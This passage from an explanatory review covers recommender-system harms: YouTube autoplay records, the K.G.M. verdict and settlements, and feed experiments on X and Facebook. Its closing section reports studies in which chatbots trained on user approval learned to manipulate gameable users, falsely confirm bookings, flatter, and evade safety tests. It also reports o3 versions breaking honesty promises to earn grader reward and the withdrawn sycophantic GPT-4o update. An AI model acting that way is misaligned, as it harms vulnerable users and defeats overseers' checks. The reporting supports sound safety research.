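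In its 2025 assessments for the EU, Meta described an "ecosystem of controls" that includes more private settings for users under 16 and tools for parents. Much of the evidence it gave concerned harmful posts. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, Facebook removed 6.8 million items under its rules on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. Chapman and Steinberg object that such a number doesn't show whether the risk to users has fallen. It also doesn't measure the effects of autoplay or scrolling, which can keep someone up late watching harmless videos.

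### YouTube

*Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) extends the comparison to YouTube and Snap. The clearest measurement of a single feature in the released records is of YouTube's autoplay, which the company launched in 2015, expecting it to increase watch time. Autoplay immediately raised watch time by 8 per cent on desktop computers and 4 per cent overall, though part of the 4 per cent may have come from videos that kept playing after the viewer had stopped watching. Executives called it "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history". By comparison, Kuaishou's method for valuing relationships between viewers and creators raised average watch time on its short-video feed by 0.131 per cent. The companies and periods differ, but a simple fixed feature can evidently affect use far more than an elaborate learning system.

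Autoplay's share of watch time roughly doubled at night, according to the plaintiffs' account of YouTube's research. In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. Staff described the switch to turn it back on as "very prominent" and easy to understand, while the tools for limiting screen time were reportedly buried in the settings. Safe defaults can protect teenagers who keep them, but designers weaken that protection if they make the defaults much easier to undo than to strengthen.

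YouTube trained its recommender to maximise watch time, and the system learned which videos would keep each person watching. A senior engineer wrote that focusing on watch time had meant "essentially ignoring the initial intention the user had when coming to YouTube". Someone who came to learn how to fix a tap might stay for an hour of unrelated videos. From 2016 YouTube measured satisfaction alongside engagement, but a 2019 strategy document still included the aim to "increase habitual users", partly by identifying interests that bring people back often and introducing more users to them.

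In a 2018 review of outside studies, YouTube's research team warned that recommendations could contribute to an "addiction cycle". The phrase has attracted attention because it came from inside the company, but the review did not test YouTube's own recommender. It shows that the company had reason to investigate, but not how often such a cycle occurs.

According to company documents for a 2019 strategy meeting, American teenagers watched YouTube for an average of 88 minutes a day, and about 7 per cent of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights. In surveys of users up to the age of 24, 30 per cent said that YouTube had cut into their sleep, 23 per cent that they lost track of time, and 20 per cent that it had interfered with work or school. About 13 per cent, or some 36 million people, regretted how long they had stayed on YouTube in the past week.

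YouTube told the EU that it turns on break and bedtime reminders by default for users under 18 to encourage healthier habits and more active choices. In an internal discussion of goals for 2025, staff wrote that they did not know whether the reminders "work" and "haven't looked too deeply". This is evidence of poor testing, though it doesn't show that the reminders fail. YouTube was able to measure a 4 per cent gain from autoplay, so it could presumably have measured whether users stop watching after a bedtime reminder.

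In 2024 and 2025, YouTube also tried to limit learned effects by introducing safeguards against recommending videos on sensitive topics one after another. Its 2024 strategy had named poor-quality recommendations, which could make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal, as one of the main challenges for teenagers' wellbeing. As with the reminders, Chapman and Steinberg found no published figures showing whether the safeguards work.

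### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a case about some of these features, brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. She had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. After a five-week trial, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums.

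The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube filed one on 13 July, but both companies still had to file their arguments.

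Meta responded publicly that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app," according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). YouTube had argued at the trial that it is a video service, not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Neither argument would rule out harm from a particular feature, because a problem can have several causes and autoplay works the same way whatever the service is called.

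K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Throughout the trial, the companies objected to questions that came close to content. This helps explain why the American lawsuits have revealed more about features that people designed than about what recommenders learned to show. The records don't establish that designed features do most of the harm, because the lawyers had less reason to investigate what recommenders learned.

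A verdict about one person also can't be used to estimate the average harm to users. K.G.M. is one of thousands of people who have sued because they believe social media harmed them, rather than a typical user picked at random. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence contributed substantially to her problems, but not how many other people have similar problems or what share of the harm came from each feature.

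Suppose a feature seriously harms one user in 200 and has no effect on the others. A jury could rightly find in favour of a harmed user, even though a study of average well-being would accurately show almost no effect. An appeal court could also overturn the verdict because the judge had allowed inadmissible evidence, but that would not show that the feature is safe.

### Other verdicts and settlements

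The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. The state had sued under consumer protection law, largely over Meta's failure to protect children from predators, so the case offers less evidence about addictive design. Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico later won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate data privacy case.

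Most of the other large cases have ended without a verdict. In May 2026 TikTok, Snap, YouTube and Meta settled a case from Breathitt County, Kentucky, the first school district case due for trial in the federal courts. A trial of the states' claims against Meta had just begun in Oakland, California, when the company settled on 26 August. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that the agreement covers 51 attorneys general. Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion, and another $5 billion if its competitors accept similar commitments. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida was still suing in November.

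Fortune (2026) reports that Meta continued to deny wrongdoing. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, so Meta had a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win. The size of the settlement is therefore poor evidence of how much harm Instagram or Facebook caused.

TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before trial. The state had argued that the algorithm's highly specific recommendations were addictive and harmful to children, and that TikTok knew this. Katherine Robertson, a senior lawyer for the state, accused platforms of "manipulating kids to get addicted to their product" (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*). Because of the settlement, no court has ruled on Alabama's claim. Keller puts the initial payment at $116.2 million and considers TikTok's commitments weaker than Meta's.

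The agreement nevertheless covers both designed features and learned recommendations. Teenagers in Alabama will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. TikTok must also prompt them to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. It must bar them from the app between midnight and 6 a.m. and limit them to two hours a day. If that limit holds, a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app will have that time cut by about half, compared with the 5 per cent cut that TikTok's managers had once been willing to accept.

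## What experiments on real users show about feeds

Company records show what some platforms knew about their users, but they are poor evidence of how a feed affects people in general. Researchers test this by giving randomly chosen people a different feed and comparing them with people who keep the usual one. The two groups start out alike on average, so differences too large to be chance come from the feed.

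Experiments on real users provide strong evidence about whether feed ranking changes what people see, mixed evidence about whether it changes how they feel or what they believe, and little evidence about whether it changes what they later want.

Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about eight of the others, and an effect of 0.03 SD would move them past about one.

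### What people see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users answered questions about all the tweets, in mixed order.

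The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 SD), and more partisanship and hostility to political opponents (by 0.24 SD each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Users' choices of whom to follow can't explain these differences, because the chronological feed already reflected those choices.

The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, the ranking seems to have favoured engagement over what users said they wanted.

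Milli and colleagues also used these answers to pick the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the roughly 20 available. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets by the user's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents hardly changed. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side, but the pool was small and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of it.

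For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds of X (Twitter until July 2023) in summer 2023. The table shows how often some kinds of post appeared. The categories overlap.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
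| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The average post in X's algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking evidently has a large effect on what users see. The biggest change in the table is that ranking cuts posts from news organisations by more than half.

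Ranking doesn't push people towards extreme material on every platform. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on research suggesting that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically watch there. Other studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

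### Political feelings and beliefs

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the political results of the three-month test of chronological feeds mentioned in the first section. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers expected chronological feeds to reduce polarisation. The feeds changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

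Two related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users, some of whom saw less from politically like-minded sources for three months. The other experiment removed most reshared posts, also for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that people saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but that their attitudes did not change significantly.

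A chronological feed may be a poor test because it changes many things at once. On Facebook, it contained more material from moderate sources, but also 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. These changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials with a total of 1,256 American users of X, recruited in the summer of 2024. A browser extension altered the feeds of some of them for a week. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed in one trial, with 727 people, and added more of them in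 the other, with 529.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two trials moved feelings in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants also noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

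In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

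Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares this with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, though that figure measured only warmth towards the other party. The paper acknowledges that the change in the index is small. All five alternatives reduced the index, but only two did so significantly on their own: adding news (0.044 SD) and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD).

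In these two experiments, the researchers changed feeds to alter exposure to particular content. The results show that feeds can affect political feelings, but not that the platforms' own ranking makes people more hostile. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed for seven weeks and found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

Results for video are also mostly null, at least over short periods. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with just under 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers controlled how partisan the recommendations were, and participants chose what to watch. More slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people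 watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views. The experiments are good evidence against rapid radicalisation of ordinary viewers, but they could not test the effect of watching a slanted feed every day for a year.

### Mood and mental health

Feeds can affect mood quickly. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made readers feel angrier than chronological ones did (by 0.27 SD), but also slightly happier (by 0.12 SD). When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed, people asked while scrolling rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale. Surveys after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions, so the effect probably faded quickly.

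The evidence so far doesn't show that using calmer feeds for months improves mental health. The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that even removing unpleasant content harmed users. They followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and, for a randomly selected group, hid posts and comments that a classifier scored as toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD in this group and were still higher after 12 weeks. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

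The researchers suggest that people lost touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. This is one fairly small experiment, and it tested hiding posts, not ranking them lower. But it shows why measuring a reduction in anger during a session can't replace measuring long-term well-being.

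There is some evidence that an algorithmic feed itself can harm mental health. In *The Dark Side of Social Media*, Mandile used Instagram's 2016 switch from a chronological to an algorithmic feed as a natural experiment. A long-running Dutch survey had questioned the same people before and after the switch. Mandile compared changes among Instagram users with changes among people who used only other social media, and found that depression increased among the Instagram users.

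This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Anything else that affected only Instagram users could produce the same result, and Instagram also introduced Stories, its disappearing posts, in 2016. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

### Learning about users or changing them

A feed could also change what people want, but Ashton and Franklin warned that this is hard to distinguish from the feed learning what they want. Suppose crash videos make up 5 per cent of one viewer's watching in January and 30 per cent in June. She may always have liked them, and the feed took months to detect it. She may have become interested after taking a job with the ambulance service in March, and the feed adjusted. Or she may have had little interest until the feed kept showing them to her.

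All three histories could leave the same log, in which she watches more crash videos as the feed shows her more. Adding the logs of a million other viewers doesn't make it possible to tell the histories apart, because those viewers' feeds were also responding to them. Measuring her interest from her clicks doesn't either, since she can click only on what the feed offers.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, made one of the few attempts to look for preference manipulation in a commercial system. The study used public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how much effort people need to show a recommender that their tastes have changed. For a category such as thrillers, the calculation works roughly as follows:

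1. Each of a reader's ratings is multiplied by how closely the book fits the category, and the results for each period are added up to give a preference score.
2. The reader's normal range is the recent average score, plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. A reader whose score goes from above this range to below it counts as having changed preferences.
4. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. If a reader's scores on the way down are 4, 5 and 3, the barrier is 12.

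After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the two decades. This would fit with Amazon's recommendations increasingly locking readers into their existing tastes, but there are other possible explanations. The data don't include what Amazon recommended, or any readers who had no recommendations. Amazon's system probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings. The barrier can also be measured only for people who rate many books and then lose interest in a category, about 50,000 of some 15 million users. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun".

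A randomised experiment can separate the explanations. If researchers give similar people different feeds for several months and then offer everyone the same choices, the feeds must have caused any difference in what the groups choose. Even then, the feeds may not have changed what people fundamentally want. Freitas-Groff points out in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* that someone introduced to a new YouTube channel may watch more of its videos simply because she now knows it exists.

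### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to testing for lasting changes. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

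The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with similar people who kept their old setting. Only the effects in the "on" column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
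| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It also raised their engagement by 0.14 SD. Party loyalty did not change.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people had followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. Among newly exposed users who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0 per cent of the comparison group. Even with the algorithm off, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

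This may also explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect. Participants had used ranked feeds for years, and the chronological posts they saw for three months came from accounts that the ranking may have led them to follow.

But the two columns of the table describe different kinds of people. Those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately rejected X's default, and they may respond differently to new content. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. They also had data on followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed.

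People may follow a new account more because they have discovered it than because their tastes have changed. The shift in opinions is harder to explain that way, although people may have changed their minds because they learned new facts or heard more about some issues than others. The experiment is good evidence that a real feed can have lasting effects on people's choices and opinions, but it can't show how much their underlying preferences changed.

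### Why short experiments can miss slow changes

An experiment can detect only effects that stand out from chance differences between groups. With 5,000 people in each group, an effect smaller than about 0.04 SD will usually not be statistically significant. If a feed shifted people's tastes by 0.01 SD a month, a three-month experiment would probably miss the total shift of 0.03 SD. After five years at the same rate, the shift would reach 0.6 SD, which is larger than any effect on attitudes in these studies.

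It might not continue, though. The anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured seems to have faded quickly, and people may resist a feed or get bored with it. A null result over three months is evidence against large, fast effects, but only weak evidence for or against slow ones. Someone who believes in slow manipulation therefore still needs evidence of it, and the limits of the experiments don't provide any.

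Stray and colleagues argue that six months is probably long enough to capture the full effect of a new ranking on an individual, because experience at platforms suggests that users adjust within about three months. That may be true of how people use an app, but it is less clear that their political attitudes or tastes settle as quickly.

An experiment on scattered individuals would not capture effects that depend on everyone having the same feed, however long it ran. If ranking rewards outrage, creators may learn to produce more of it, and their posts then reach people with chronological feeds too. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds would miss this shared effect. Milli and colleagues note that it could make the long-term effects of Twitter's ranking larger than the differences they measured.

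### What averages can hide

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed raised hostility by one standard deviation (SD) in 2 per cent of its users and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, too small for most of these experiments to detect. Two per cent of YouTube's roughly 247 million regular American users is about five million people. Researchers quoted by Paul in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* say that even a low level of amplification of extremist videos can do damage across so many people over time.

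The experiment on hiding toxic posts shows signs of such uneven effects. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points. If symptoms followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 SD, at most about 6 per cent of people would cross any one threshold. Counting two scales raises that limit, but a rise of 12 points would still be hard to reach because anxiety and depression overlap. Either some people were affected much more than others or chance inflated the figure. The estimated harm was 0.21 SD for people who mainly used X, 0.17 for Facebook and 0.01 for Reddit.

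Estimates for subgroups are less reliable than overall results because each group is smaller and because researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance. For example, the conservative shift on X seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents and left Democrats largely unaffected, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to test this properly.

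The experiments may also leave out the people most at risk. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, they analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. All were adults. The American lawsuits mostly concern teenagers, but none of these field experiments tested how feeds affect them.

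### Whether any feed has changed users to raise its reward

None of these studies has shown that a deployed recommender shifted people's preferences because doing so raised its reward. To show that, researchers would need evidence that the feed changed what people wanted, that the change increased the reward used in training, and that the system chose its recommendations differently as a result. The simulations described earlier could test all three because their creators controlled the users, the reward and the training, none of which outside researchers control on a real platform.

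In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithm changed people's opinions and whom they followed, and increased their engagement. But the algorithm may have promoted conservative activists simply because their posts already drew many reactions, or because of decisions by the company. Users' opinions could then have changed as a side effect, without influencing which posts were chosen. The researchers did not have the training records that might distinguish these explanations.

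Some evidence also suggests that feeds are not especially good at maximising use. When Stray and colleagues altered the ranking, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X's system had learned to shape its users to keep them on the site as long as possible, replacing part of its ranking should have reduced their time there. But X may have been pursuing another target, and the extension measured only desktop use.

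Freitas-Groff suggests more generally that changing people is difficult, so for current systems the gains from doing it may be tiny compared with the gains from showing people what they already like. This is plausible but untested. A platform could test it by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a long-horizon policy for a year, then giving both groups the same feed and comparing what they choose.

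## Chatbots and AI companions trained on user approval

Outside researchers cannot control how a platform trains its feed, but they can download a language model and train it on approval themselves. Such experiments show that a system can win approval in ways that harm or deceive the person giving it, in which case the approval is called gameable feedback. Most of these experiments used simulated users, and the evidence about real users comes mainly from companies' accounts, audits of apps, and interviews.

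### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text and is then trained to give answers that people prefer. Developers have usually paid people to judge the answers, but users' reactions cost nothing and arrive constantly. Users can rate a reply explicitly with a thumbs-up, and developers can also infer approval when someone keeps talking, accepts a reply without asking for another, or comes back the next day.

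Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, is an early deployed case. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made its chatbot more engaging:

1. Software labelled millions of past replies automatically. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and did not ask the app to regenerate it.
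2. A small network, called a reward model, learned to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The reward model only chose among the chatbot's replies and did not change the chatbot itself. The method still lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. A 30-day trial on new users compared three ways of labelling a good reply. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

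| What counted as a good reply | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding only continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which return visits are a better guide to benefit than session length. Irvine and colleagues assume people talk longer because they are enjoying themselves. They did not measure well-being or examine how the chosen replies differed, so the extra messages could reflect better stories, more emotional pressure or both.

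### An experiment with simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the chatbot itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users might. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make its best-rated replies more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

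They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs | Support for giving in | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | Falsely confirm the booking, discourage the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
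| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. The original model had rarely given them, though it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions. The model learned to manipulate people without being shown how, because its replies varied at random and training reinforced those that got better ratings.

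At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. The researchers then made the temptation setting more realistic by having most users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else sound advice.

A hypothetical example shows how a model can learn to target gameable users even when they are rare. Suppose sound advice pleases 80 per cent of ordinary users and 30 per cent of gameable ones, while encouragement pleases 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of gameable ones. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice pleases 79.0 per cent of all users, encouraging everyone pleases 11.6 per cent, and encouraging only the gameable users pleases 80.2 per cent. Targeting therefore gains only 1.2 percentage points overall compared with giving everyone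 sound advice, but the model learns from individual conversations, and in those with gameable users the gain is 60 points.

To target gameable users, the chatbot needs some way to tell them apart from other users. In the experiment, it received a short description of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent and that the others were independent. The chatbot still targeted gameable users when the descriptions did not call them gullible. A commercial chatbot might find similar cues in its memory of past conversations or in the way someone writes.

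### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues used published tests to check the trained models for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the scores did not differ. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so a model that targets a small group of users can look safe.

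The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. In the temptation setting, this did little to reduce harmful replies, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those scores could have wrongly concluded that the problem was under control.

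Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. The researchers discarded conversations that another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled harmful. In the temptation and political settings, this removed much of the worst material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

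The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, even though training had never rewarded written reasoning. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer, so these justifications are not proof of intent.

### How far the result extends

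The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-action setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. The models were also small. Problems emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models too, but the largest of these had 27 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far more capable.

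The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses people already have, even when it is trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. It does not show a chatbot cultivating users over a long period. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's replies were to gameable users than to others.

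Larger models targeted gameable users less in the temptation setting (rank correlation between size and targeting of −0.84) but more in the risky-action and political settings (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers traced the reversal to details of the settings, such as whether the instructions cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to work out from a user's writing that the user was gameable. Most safety tests were poor predictors of which models would become harmful, but a sycophancy test predicted this well in the risky-action setting.

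The training method also mattered. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the 2024 experiment drew 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated. A rare harmful reply could therefore strongly influence the model if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same message, so the model mostly learned from replies it was already fairly likely to write. They conclude that a model's existing safety training gives some protection under this method.

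In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two models with 8 billion parameters learned to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other.

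Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. One model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, or roughly five more pitches in a test of 1,024 products. That model barely improved at winning customers, so the extra misleading claims can't have helped it much. In the study's one test on real people, participants preferred the pitches the other model wrote after training to its original ones in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons, so training on simulated approval can improve a model's appeal to real people.

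### When the grader is not the user

Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to give replies that earned users' approval, but it may not have represented approval as a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded in training. In their study, an automated program rather than a user graded the model's work.

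The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

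A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 per cent if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In separate tests of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also chose the grader's preferences over users' more often when the two conflicted.

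These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to do whatever it believes earns reward. If a company built its grader from user ratings, the same tendency could lead a chatbot to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this or show that o3 learned to please or manipulate people, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of coding task they used.

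### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

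Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company found that ChatGPT's memory of a user makes sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

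The update had done well in OpenAI's checks before release. Users who tried it in a small live test seemed to like it, and none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision and began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

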